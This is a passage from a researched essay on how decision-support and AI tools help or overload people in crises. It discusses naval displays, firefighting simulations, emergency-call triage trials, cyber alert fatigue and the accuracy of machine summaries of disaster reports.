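A timeline below the side view shows the responses that the ship's orders call for, such as a radio warning. It lines up with the aircraft's distance, so the officer can see which responses are due and which the ship has already made. Another panel lists the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with missing information and assumptions. For instance, an officer may have to assume that the aircraft carries a weapon to call it a threat, and could send a friendly plane to check.

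On the *Vincennes*, the arrow would have contradicted the reports of a descent. The evidence panel might have helped, since Aegis itself never matched the military code to the airliner. But the timeline could have added to the pressure to fire by showing how little time was left. And the correct altitude was already on the console in front of the air-defense officer, who didn't look at it.

### The test with eight teams

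Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of this display, without its own map, on eight teams of expert officers in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in total, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions off a coast in which a very large number of contacts appeared in a short time, including many whose identity or intentions were unclear. The table shows the main results.

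| Measure | Change with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Naming the critical contacts when asked | More named early and midway, no difference late |
| Defending against imminent threats | More often on time |
| Warning contacts or aiming fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Exchanging sensor data aloud | Less often |
| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | No reliable difference |

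The first result matters most for concurrent crises. At set times during each scenario, the researchers asked the officers which contacts were most important and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. The dangerous contacts were probably obvious to everyone late in a scenario, so the prototype's benefit was that officers noticed them sooner. In the drone experiments, failing to notice a problem caused much longer delays than waiting for a busy operator.

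The drop in talk suggests that the prototype passed Simon's test, even though it was an extra screen. Officers had less need to ask each other for an aircraft's speed or altitude because they could see it. They asked about as often as before where a contact was or whether it had responded to a warning, and the prototype gave little or no help with those questions. Since officers talked less only about information the screen showed, the drop was probably due to the display rather than the excitement of trying something new.

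According to the paper's summary, the prototype contributed to greater confidence and lower workload, but the results include no measurement of either. The researchers had also predicted that better-informed teams would delay provocative actions such as warnings. They found no difference in how many contacts the teams warned, then suggested that warnings might be a poor measure because a commander with a good picture of the situation could reasonably hold back. That may be true, but the results still don't confirm the prediction.

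A larger gap is that the results omit how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft. Teams with the prototype defended themselves more readily against real threats, which could mean that they told threats from airliners more accurately or that they were quicker to act against everything. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding mistaken attacks, but they had only just tried it, so their ratings are weak evidence that it would prevent such attacks.

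### Which parts the officers used

Once a minute, observers recorded what each officer was looking at. On average, officers were looking at the prototype in 66 percent of these samples, mostly at the summary of a contact, the contact's history and the timeline of responses. Captains used the prototype somewhat more than tactical action officers did. The tactical action officers spent a larger share of their time with it reading numbers and sensor data.

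The officers looked at the evidence panel less often, but said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to think. Rogers had less than a minute once the airliner was close, so he would probably have had little use for it then. It could have helped him more in the preceding minutes, and could also help more in a crisis that lasts for days. A panel that compared each contact with known threats was unpopular, and the designers dropped it from the next version. The teams always had all the panels or none, so the experiment can't show which panels produced the gains.

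The officers also asked for a longer list of priorities, a link between the display and the map, and the ability to override the ranking. The researchers concluded that officers judge a contact partly by what other contacts are doing. A ranked list can hide those connections, because two aircraft that look harmless separately may be worrying together.

### Firefighters with more to work with

In Australia, the psychologists Mary Omodei, Jim McLennan and their colleagues studied what happens when a commander gets more information. They used a computer simulation called Networked Fire Chief, in which fires break out on a map and spread with the wind across forest, pasture and houses. The commander sends trucks and helicopters to put out the fires and to refill with water. The score depends on how much of the landscape survives.

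In *More Is Better?* (2005), Omodei, McLennan and colleagues varied the resources commanders had, including information and firefighting equipment, and compared their scores. They reported that people with more resources could do worse.

A commander with too many trucks could leave some parked and do as well as before, but the researchers proposed that people feel a pull to use whatever is available, even when using it takes more attention than they have. Leaving a truck idle beside a burning forest looks like negligence, and most people would find it hard to ignore a report that might matter.

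A small calculation shows how the pull could do harm. Suppose each order takes the commander 10 seconds, and a truck then works for 50 seconds before it needs another order. Six trucks keep the commander fully busy, and each works for 50 seconds of every 60, so together they do the work of five trucks that never stop. With nine trucks, the commander gets back to each one only every 90 seconds, so each works for 50 seconds of every 90, and all nine still do the work of five.

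If the crowded map also adds two seconds to each order, the nine trucks do a sixth less work than the six did. The commander has no time to notice a new fire with either six or nine trucks, but would have some with five. These numbers are invented. Real fire services avoid much of the problem by giving some trucks to another officer.

Extra information can have a similar effect without time pressure. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, some of them clinical psychologists, a patient's history in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent, while their accuracy stayed below 30 percent. A leader who asks for one more briefing before deciding may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

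A simulation with a single score leaves out most of a fire commander's work, such as managing exhausted crews and talking to frightened residents. *Decision Making Effectiveness in Wildfire Incident Management Teams* (Omodei, Holgate and colleagues, 2006) combined simulation experiments with wildfire reports, interviews and observation of teams. Research on local incident commanders also suggests that effective ones quickly picked out the most relevant facts and acted as if they understood the limits of their own attention. This fits the idea that a good commander knows what to leave alone, but it doesn't show that extra resources made real commanders worse.

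### Arranging information or adding to it

The Navy officers and the fire commanders both received something extra, so the results don't support a simple rule that less is better. The Navy prototype organized the ship's existing data around a few decisions: which contact to look at, whether it was a threat, and which response was due. Officers could then look up an answer instead of asking for it. The additions in the fire simulation gave commanders more to consider or direct, and they had to work out what was worth using.

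This is a plausible reason for the different results, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and measures. A better test would give the same commanders the same reports in two forms, in order of arrival and organized by decision, and increase the number of reports in each. If organization matters, performance should fall later or more slowly when the reports are organized by decision.

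Organizing information around decisions also requires knowing in advance what the decisions will be. The Navy's designers could draw a timeline of responses because a warship has standing orders for an approaching aircraft. A prime minister's staff could draw a similar timeline for a flood or a pandemic only if someone had already planned the response. In February 2020, Britain still had much of that planning to finish.

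Both groups did their experiments before the current generation of AI, and the naval test had only eight teams. Morrison and colleagues were already testing a second version of the display in 1996. Schmorrow's *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (1998) examined how easy the system was to use, and Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* set out plans to combine the system with training. More recently, Kern et al. used wearable sensors and immersive simulations to study emergency responders, and argued for decision support that suits the way responders think. None of these studies repeats the original comparisons, and there seems to be no published replication of either the naval test or the fire experiments.

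## Machine alerts in emergency calls: the Copenhagen trial

Emergency call centers have tested triage tools on real emergencies, whereas the naval and firefighting researchers could only simulate them. The software estimates how likely each call is to be urgent and flags it if the estimate passes a set threshold. A crisis room that receives more reports than anyone can read has much the same problem, since its staff must find a few urgent items among many that can wait.

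### Nine correct flags out of 58

Suppose a crisis room receives 1,000 reports an hour, of which 10 are urgent. A triage tool flags 90 percent of the urgent reports (9) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest (about 49). Staff then have about 58 reports to read instead of 1,000, but one urgent report is among the roughly 940 that the tool did not flag, and they have no particular reason to open it.

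Even a tool that is wrong about only 5 percent of ordinary reports produces mostly false flags when ordinary reports outnumber urgent ones by 99 to one. If a thousand reports included one urgent one instead of ten, staff would get about 50 false flags and at most one correct one.

Whoever runs the tool can raise the threshold to get fewer flags or lower it to miss fewer urgent reports. The table adds two more invented settings to the example and assumes that each flag takes a minute to check.

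| Threshold | Urgent reports flagged | Other reports flagged | Flags that are correct | Checking time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 41 percent | 17 minutes |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 49 of 990 | 15 percent | 58 minutes |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 5 percent | 3 hours 28 minutes |

With the low threshold, the software misses no urgent reports, but it takes four people to keep up with the flags. With only two, some urgent reports wait in a backlog. Better software can reduce both missed reports and false alarms, while changing the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

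The same tradeoff exists without software. Call handlers in England listen for certain descriptions that suggest a cardiac arrest, and *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (2021) concludes that adding more terms to their protocol would do more harm than good. It would send more ambulances to people whose hearts had not stopped and leave other patients worse off.

### What happened in Copenhagen

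When someone's heart stops, a bystander needs to start chest compressions at once, so the dispatcher has to recognize it from the caller's description. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help. Their system analyzed the words of each call to Copenhagen's emergency medical service and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

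The service received 226,130 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The servers were too small and often failed, so the software processed only 169,049 of those calls. These included 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, or fewer than seven per 1,000 calls. The software flagged 85.0 percent of the arrests, while dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent. But when dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the software.

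The researchers randomly divided 5,242 flagged calls into two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the system recorded the alert but did not show it. They then excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
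| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1 percent | 90.5 percent |
| Average time until the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognized the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8 percent | 61.9 percent |

All the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show that the alert was useless. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers without the alert already recognized 90.5 percent of these arrests, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect between a loss of two points and a gain of seven, and a gain of seven would be well worth having.

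The comparison also leaves out the 2,122 false alerts that dispatchers saw. The researchers estimated how many extra ambulance dispatches such alerts could cause but did not measure how much the alerts distracted dispatchers from their callers.

### Why good detection changed so little

Without any help, dispatchers noticed most of the arrests that the software could detect. They did better on the flagged calls than on arrests in general, which suggests that many of the same cases were easy for both to detect, such as when a caller says that her husband has collapsed and isn't breathing.

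The alert also came only slightly before dispatchers recognized the arrest. It was ahead by an average of 20 seconds in the group that saw it and 22 seconds in the group from which it was hidden, so dispatchers took about as long to recognize the arrest whether or not they saw the alert. Many were probably already asking the questions that would establish whether the patient was in arrest.

In 22 calls, though, a correct alert was on the screen but the dispatcher still failed to recognize the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues blame poor compliance and say they should have given dispatchers more training. The software gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert could check it only by questioning the caller further.

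Dispatchers also had fairly good reason to doubt the alerts. Across both groups, they failed to recognize 54 arrests that the software had flagged, but the software also raised 1,519 false alerts in calls where dispatchers had not sent the full cardiac arrest response. By this rough count, the software was right about once in every 29 disagreements, so a dispatcher who learned from experience to trust her own judgment over the alert would nearly always have been correct.

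But the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have made 28 extra emergency responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognized, and sent 2.7 percent more ambulances with lights and sirens. A city with ambulances to spare might accept that. If so, it would do better to require dispatchers to send an ambulance after every alert than to rely on them to trust alerts they have often seen turn out wrong.

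An alert could help more where dispatchers miss more cardiac arrests. Viereck, Møller and colleagues (2017), in *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, found that dispatchers in earlier studies typically recognized about 74 percent of arrests. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial's control group recognized 90.5 percent, which left much less room for improvement.

### Newer software, few new trials

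The Copenhagen software is older than today's large language models, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what a current system could detect. The problems of timing and trust would remain with better software, though fewer false alerts should make it easier to trust.

There is little newer evidence from live calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomized trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. Two studies used large language models, both on simulated calls or written scenarios. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, chose the same patient as paramedics for the next ambulance in 76.5 percent of cases, and in 93.8 percent of cases where the paramedics were unanimous.

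Lee and colleagues also describe a 2023 study of the errors that the Danish software made after the trial. It tended to miss cardiac arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, said that the patient was breathing normally, or had trouble with the language. A modern model would probably handle language difficulties better, but no model can do much about a caller's mistake without a follow-up question.

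*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian model that detects strokes using the words of each call and the patient's medical history. The model detected 81.0 percent of strokes and correctly classified 79.6 percent of other calls as not involving a stroke. It also identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators in Bergen had missed. These promising results need careful interpretation because 23 percent of the calls in the test data concerned strokes, far more than in an ordinary week.

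In Bergen, the actual share of calls that involve a stroke is closer to one in 100. At that rate, 1,000 calls would produce about 8 correct flags and 202 false ones, so only about 4 percent of the flags would be correct. Iversen and colleagues had not yet adjusted the threshold. Raising it would reduce false flags but lead to more missed strokes.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

The other randomized trial comes closer to a leader's problem, because it compared patients with each other. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centers at moments when one ambulance became free and several fairly low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients in the software, which, in a random half of cases, marked the one with the highest estimated risk.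 The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient would get the ambulance.

The researchers later checked which patient had been sickest, using a standard score based on measurements such as pulse and temperature. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3 percent of 660 cases with the software and 62.5 percent of 585 cases without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, since many comparisons involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by only about 7 percentage points without the software and by nearly 13 with it.

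Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that this result is fragile. They stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, partly because the work had to go into a doctoral thesis. The result only just reached statistical significance, and filling in the missing measurements with different random values could put it on either side of the threshold. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

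Still, dispatchers used this tool. They chose the patient it marked 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent when its choice was hidden. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, although the researchers had not planned to test this. Some dispatchers seem to have repeated the comparison when the software gave no answer, presumably hoping to get one.

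Several differences from Copenhagen could explain the warmer reception. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had a decision to make, whereas the Danish alert interrupted a conversation. The Swedish tool also raised no false alarms in the usual sense, because dispatchers had to put one of the patients first anyway. And the choice was hard enough for them to welcome help.

The dispatchers made little use of a color that showed how confident the software was. Its high-confidence choices were correct 78.5 percent of the time and its low-confidence ones 67.4 percent, but dispatchers followed both about equally often. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had no such indication of which predictions were unreliable.

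### AI on the line during a surge

Call centers have begun using AI without waiting for trials. In *Survey*, an article for the trade site FireRescue1, Carey (2026) cites a survey of 740 people in the field that found 42 percent of American 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating it. That figure includes centers that are only considering AI. Respondents wanted to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

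New Orleans uses AI to handle a common problem in crisis rooms, a surge of reports about the same event. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the system takes a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. It then checks whether the caller is calling about that crash. If so, it can give an update, and if not, it passes the call to a person.

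This is a sensible way to save attention, because the twentieth report of a crash rarely adds much and can delay someone with a different emergency. The narrow conditions also limit the damage from a mistake, though it would be dangerous to treat a second crash on the same road as the first. The city has used the system for about two years, but the article gives no error rate.

An AI call-taker at a badly understaffed 911 center in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 non-emergency calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). That number shows how much work the software took on, but a better measure of its value would be how often it misjudged a call, or how much sooner staff answered the urgent ones.

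A triage tool also depends on the information it receives. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance workers, and 19 described information getting worse as it passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One said that in New York a hurt toe and an amputation both arrive as "injury major", and that calls for abdominal pain had turned out to be cardiac arrests. Some had come across AI tools meant to fill such gaps and found them of limited use. Reports to a prime minister usually pass through more people than an emergency call does.

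### Cyber defenders who stop looking

Teams that defend computer networks have handled automatic alerts for years, at volumes few other workers face. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They could not deal with 67 percent of the alerts and said 83 percent were false. If the neglected alerts were no different from the rest, about 500 genuine ones would go unanswered each day. The real number should be lower, since defenders presumably ignore the least worrying alerts first, but nobody can know how much lower without opening the ignored alerts.

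Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after too many alerts that turned out not to matter. It also occurs in hospitals. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and others in which false alarms measurably slowed the response to real ones. It is sensible to ignore a type of alert that is almost always harmless, but people who do so can miss the rare one that matters.

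The researchers give the example of a submarine sailor who runs the combat systems and is also supposed to watch for intrusions on a network of nearly a thousand devices. A sign of hostile software appears in the same list as a notice about old printer firmware. Some alerts result from how the system was installed and will never go away. The sailor is busiest near the surface in crowded waters, which is also when a real intrusion could do the most damage.

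Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold to the sailor's workload. Software would estimate that workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it changes course. When the sailor is busy, the software would delay minor alerts. A separate estimate of the risk of attack would lower the threshold again while the submarine was connected to outside networks.

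A similar rule might suit a crisis room, where software usually sends a minister the same stream of notices on a quiet day as during a hostage crisis. But this is a proposal, and the researchers have not tested whether such data can predict when people start to miss things. The rule could also do serious harm, because a busy leader is most likely to overlook a second crisis, and hiding more from him at that moment could make this worse.

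### Ranking crises against each other

Each dispatcher in the Copenhagen trial handled one call at a time. The software compared each call with a fixed threshold, so an alert about one patient did not lower another patient's priority. A leader's triage tool would have to rank crises against each other, because they compete for the same person's time. Ranking a minor crisis first would waste the leader's time and delay work on a more serious one.

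Such a tool also needs a common scale. The Swedish software combined four predictions, including whether the ambulance crew would find something abnormal and whether the patient would go to hospital with lights and sirens. The researchers gave the first of these a weight of four, the second a weight of two, and the other predictions one each, so that the result would behave like an established medical score. There is no established score for comparing a bank run with a flood. Whoever chose the weights would be making political decisions about whose problems matter more, perhaps without realizing it.

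The Swedish trial was also simpler in that dispatchers left out cases where distance or conditions at the scene affected the choice, so that the software compared only medical risk. A leader can't leave out such factors. Two crises may need the same helicopters, or one may be hopeless without an ally's help. The naval officers wanted to be able to override their ranked list of contacts for much the same reason.

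The ranking would also favor those who report well. A department that sends hourly figures gives the software plenty of data, while a town that has lost its telephone lines sends nothing, even though it may be in the worst trouble. Officials would soon learn which words moved their reports up the list, and the ranking would become much less useful once every report contained them. A crisis room therefore needs someone to ask why a place has gone quiet, because a list of incoming reports will not prompt that question.

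### Crises that build slowly

Ranking crises by urgency can lead to disaster even if the ranking is correct every day. On 16 February 2020, Britain had nine confirmed cases of Covid-19 and severe floods from Storm Dennis. A tool that ranked the two by immediate danger would have correctly put the floods first.

Suppose an outbreak has 10 cases and doubles every three days. Each morning a new emergency puts 100 people in danger, and the leader has time for only one problem a day. If the tool ranks problems by the number of people affected now, the outbreak comes second until the eleventh day, when it passes 100 cases. Dealing with it on the first day might have delayed the response to one ordinary emergency.

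Some slow crises never appear as a single item. Conklin and colleagues warn that an overloaded operator will fail to connect a slow series of medium-severity alerts from different parts of a network that together reveal an intruder. For a government, a similar series could be a rise in hospital admissions, a shortage of one medicine and a few odd reports from an embassy, each sent to a different department and none alarming enough to reach the leader. A tool that scores each report separately will miss this pattern, however well it sets its threshold. Software that looks for connections between weak reports might catch it, but would probably also find many meaningless connections.

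It would help leaders following several crises to go back and check on the less urgent ones, as ambulance dispatchers do. Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 Swedish dispatchers about what they do when ambulances run short. The dispatchers keep less urgent patients in a queue that some call the waiting room, and they or the nurses go back to ask whether anything has changed. The researchers warn that without these checks, waiting patients can become "invisible" and staff may notice too late that someone is getting worse. Dispatchers also accept longer waits for some patients to keep an ambulance free for the next call, but few leaders keep time free in their diaries for the next crisis.

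A crisis room could build such reviews into its triage tool. The tool could rank problems by how much worse they would be after another day's delay, which would have put the outbreak in the example much higher. That ranking requires a forecast, and in February 2020 the forecasts were poor because Britain was doing so few tests. A cruder method that needs no forecast is to raise a problem's priority the longer it waits. Many computer operating systems do this with tasks, so that even the least important one eventually runs.

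Staff can also read a random sample of what the tool did not flag. Conklin and colleagues want their submarine system to require regular reviews of this kind. In the example of 1,000 reports an hour, reading 20 of the unflagged ones each hour would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding the urgent one, so sampling does not replace a good threshold. Over a week, though, it would find three or four missed reports, enough to give staff some idea of what the tool tends to miss.

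## Machine summaries of crisis reports

A triage tool leaves the reports unchanged, but a summarisation tool replaces them, and someone who has only the summary can't see what is missing from it. A missing figure leaves an empty space on a dashboard like the one in Downing Street in 2020, but a summary of a flood report that omits a sentence about a dam reads just as smoothly without it.

### From thousands of messages to one page

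Situation reports are dated updates that emergency teams share during a crisis. People commonly compile the first one by hand within 24 hours and then update it daily, according to LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, the web page of a 2026 competition to automate the work. A typical automated system collects messages, removes duplicates, selects the relevant ones, writes the report and attaches sources.

A machine summary can only draw on the texts collected for it. One research collection on Hurricane Florence in 2018 holds about 180,000 short texts from 15 days, or about 12,000 a day (*DQNC2S*, 2024). Even a large collection can have big gaps. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) tested machine reports on Cyclone Idai that were generated from posts in English, although the cyclone did much of its damage in Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese.

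Software then looks for repeated messages, usually by measuring how similar they are in wording or meaning. "The death toll has risen to 12" and "the death toll has risen to 21" score as nearly identical, and a program that merges them may keep the wrong one. Merging also hides how many people reported something. Reports from forty residents who each saw a levee leaking are better evidence than one rumor that forty people copied, but either can end up as a single line in the summary.

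Machine summaries probably lose the most information when the system selects what to include. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that cuts documents into four-sentence passages, groups them by topic and has a language model write questions about each group. A second model removes questions that are vague, too political, about the long term or about places outside the country concerned. The system then searches for passages that answer the remaining questions. These rules are sensible for a report on one disaster, but they can also remove a warning about next month or a link to a crisis in a neighbouring country. SmartBook, an earlier system used for comparison, drops any topic group with only two documents, which excluded a substantial part of the study's material. Early signs of trouble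 may well appear in only one or two documents.

When a model writes the summary, it can drop qualifiers, turning "up to 200 people may be missing" into "200 people are missing". It can also give a rumor the same weight as a confirmed report. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) points out that many systems treat every post they have sorted into a category as equally plausible.

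Finally, the system links each statement to a passage that supports it. The model in Decostanzi and colleagues' system sometimes cited the wrong passage, so they added a program that scores the alternatives:

score = 0.8 × word overlap + 0.2 × similarity of the passage to the question

Word overlap is the number of words the statement and the passage share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The bridge is closed" and "the bridge is not closed" share four of five words, an overlap of 0.8. A program that depends so heavily on shared words could cite a passage that contradicts the statement.

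Small losses add up, because a later step can't recover a fact that an earlier one dropped. If each of the five steps kept 95 percent of the important facts, the finished page would contain about 77 percent of them (0.95⁵).

### CrisisFACTS, 2022 and 2023

CrisisFACTS was a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors. Research teams received news stories and posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook about real disasters, grouped by day. Their software had to produce a ranked list of each day's important facts for an emergency team.

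*CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) reports the first round of tests, which covered 23 systems and eight disasters. Assessors read Wikipedia, news stories and high-priority tweets, and listed facts that might belong in an official incident report. They then checked which of these facts each system had found. On an average day, the best systems found 20 to 21 percent of these facts. Of the facts that at least one system found, 66 percent appeared on Twitter and 54 percent in news stories, and each source had many that appeared nowhere else.

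*CrisisFACTS 2023*, by Buntain, Horne and colleagues, describes the second and last round, which drew 27 entries from 11 teams. The best entry used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, and scored 17.5 percent for coverage. Another GPT-3.5 entry from the same team, which seems to have used a simpler keyword search, scored 8.7 percent. NIST's *Proceedings* describes an entry whose coverage improved when a second model reordered the search results before GPT-3.5 summarized them. The choice of passages may therefore have mattered as much as the model that summarized them.

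The low scores make the systems look worse than they are, since a summary should leave things out. In 2022 the systems also returned many relevant facts that weren't on the assessors' list, and got no credit for them. In 2023 the assessors built the list from the systems' own output, which solved that problem but meant that a fact every system missed no longer lowered any system's score. The organizers also suspected that their program for merging duplicates had treated different wordings of one fact as separate facts, which would have lowered every system's coverage.

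In other ways the scoring was too generous. It gave a closed road and a failing dam equal weight. The 2023 assessors judged whether a statement was useful and new, apparently without checking whether it was true, so a plausible false statement could have received full credit. Fewer than half of their labels were for useful facts, and about 15 percent were for news from an earlier day, which could do real harm if an official mistook it for current news.

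### Newer models, same posts

The CrisisFACTS results are dated. The organizers ended the series because they had no experienced team to run it in 2024, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Kumar's study tested a similar task much more recently. Two versions of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model that was current in August 2026, wrote reports on five disasters from samples of up to 400 tweets a day. Kumar compared 261 of these reports with 121 by UN agencies and other humanitarian organizations.

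The first comparison tested whether the reports covered 15 subjects that professionals usually include, such as displacement, food and funding. On Cyclone Idai, an AI judge scored the best group of machine reports 0.827 and the human reports 0.821. That is effectively a tie, and three other AI judges scored the human reports higher. The judges also saw only the first 20,000 characters of each human report. In a sample of long reports, this cutoff lowered the human score by 0.056, far more than the machine reports' lead of 0.006.

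The machine reports did much worse on numbers. The table gives Kumar's results for the three disasters with the most data.

| Disaster | Official figures that machine reports reproduced | Official figures for dead, injured and missing that they reproduced | Machine figures that appeared in the day's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai, 2019 | 11.0 percent | 33.0 percent | 85.4 percent |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | 5.4 percent | 52.1 percent | 90.1 percent |
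| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 8.9 percent | 12.5 percent | 85.8 percent |

Most of the figures in the machine reports came from the posts, but the posts didn't contain most of the official figures. Software matched fewer than a fifth of the official figures to any post, and when Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, only four were correct. A stronger model given the same posts would have missed the same figures. An official might still trust the report because it had a section on every expected subject.

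Kumar's results also cast doubt on the CrisisFACTS organizers' hope that automatic measures of similarity to a human-written text could replace some scoring by hand. In Kumar's test, reports that scored higher on one such measure, BERTScore, tended to cover fewer of the 15 subjects. The LT4CPR competition based half of its 2026 ranking on BERTScore.

Better sources help with missing figures, but a system can still misuse them. Decostanzi and colleagues' system used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write reports from 1,117 documents by UN agencies, aid groups and news outlets on 13 emergencies. Annotators checked 983 statements and found that the cited passages fully supported 76.4 percent of them. Between 13 and 18 percent had no support, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. About 3 percent of the citations involved invented content. Both models are now old, and current ones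 would probably make fewer of these errors.

### Broader claims and missing details

A summary can also contain errors that are harder to notice than an invented number. Suppose a report states that three of the five clinics visited on Tuesday had run out of insulin. Shortening this to "Clinics are out of insulin" implies that every clinic is out of insulin now. "Send insulin to the clinics" adds a recommendation that wasn't in the report.

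Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries of scientific papers by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Claude models did this much less often, and their summaries did not differ reliably from the originals in this respect. The odds of containing a broad claim were nearly five times as high for machine summaries as for expert summaries of the same medical articles.

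Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain broad claims. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. So did 65 of the summaries it wrote after a simple request and 80 of those it wrote when told to avoid inaccuracies. A crisis room therefore can't assume that asking for accuracy will fix the problem.

The measure is strict, since a change from past to present tense counts even if the broader claim is true. That strictness seems right in a crisis, because "the bridge was open" and "the bridge is open" can lead to different decisions. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun with later models.

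*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gives some idea of progress since then, although it tested answers to set questions about research papers rather than free-form summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers, while smaller versions of both made a few errors. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones did, so a text without errors may still lack something important.

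The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared people and a machine more directly in early 2024. It hired Amazon Web Services to test summaries of five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. ASIC staff followed the same instructions. Futurism reported that the human summaries scored 81 percent in blind scoring and the machine summaries 47 percent. Reviewers found wrong information, lost nuance and misplaced emphasis in the machine summaries, Riotact (2024) reported.

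The trial was well designed, but its result is weak evidence about current AI. It used only five submissions and tested Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. ASIC expected later models to do better, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reports that the agency discontinued the experiment, so there is no comparison with a newer model.

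### What readers do with a summary

A good score for a text doesn't show that it helps anyone make decisions. CrisisFACTS and Kumar scored the texts without observing people who used them. Decostanzi and colleagues asked five people with experience of humanitarian reports, four of them from UNICEF, to compare three systems without knowing which was which. Three of the four who ranked the systems overall preferred the new one. They liked the summary at the top and the links to sources, but found SmartBook's shorter reports easier to use. None of the systems scored well for reliability.

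These are the opinions of a handful of people. The researchers didn't measure how long the experts took, what they overlooked or whether they opened the sources. Opening the sources matters because some statements in the summaries lack full support. An average emergency in the study had 86 documents, which would take about seven hours to read at five minutes each. If a summary has 20 statements and each takes a minute to check, a reader who opens every source would spend 20 minutes and, at the rate the annotators found, discover about five statements without full support.

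So a reader who checks the summary carefully could still save most of a day. But the sources only help with checking statements that are in the summary. To find out what it left out, the reader has to go back to the 86 documents.

Without a machine summary, though, a minister may not spend seven hours reading the reports carefully. Decostanzi and colleagues cite findings that the intended readers of many UN reports seldom read them. A flawed one-page summary may be better than an excellent report if the minister would read only the summary.

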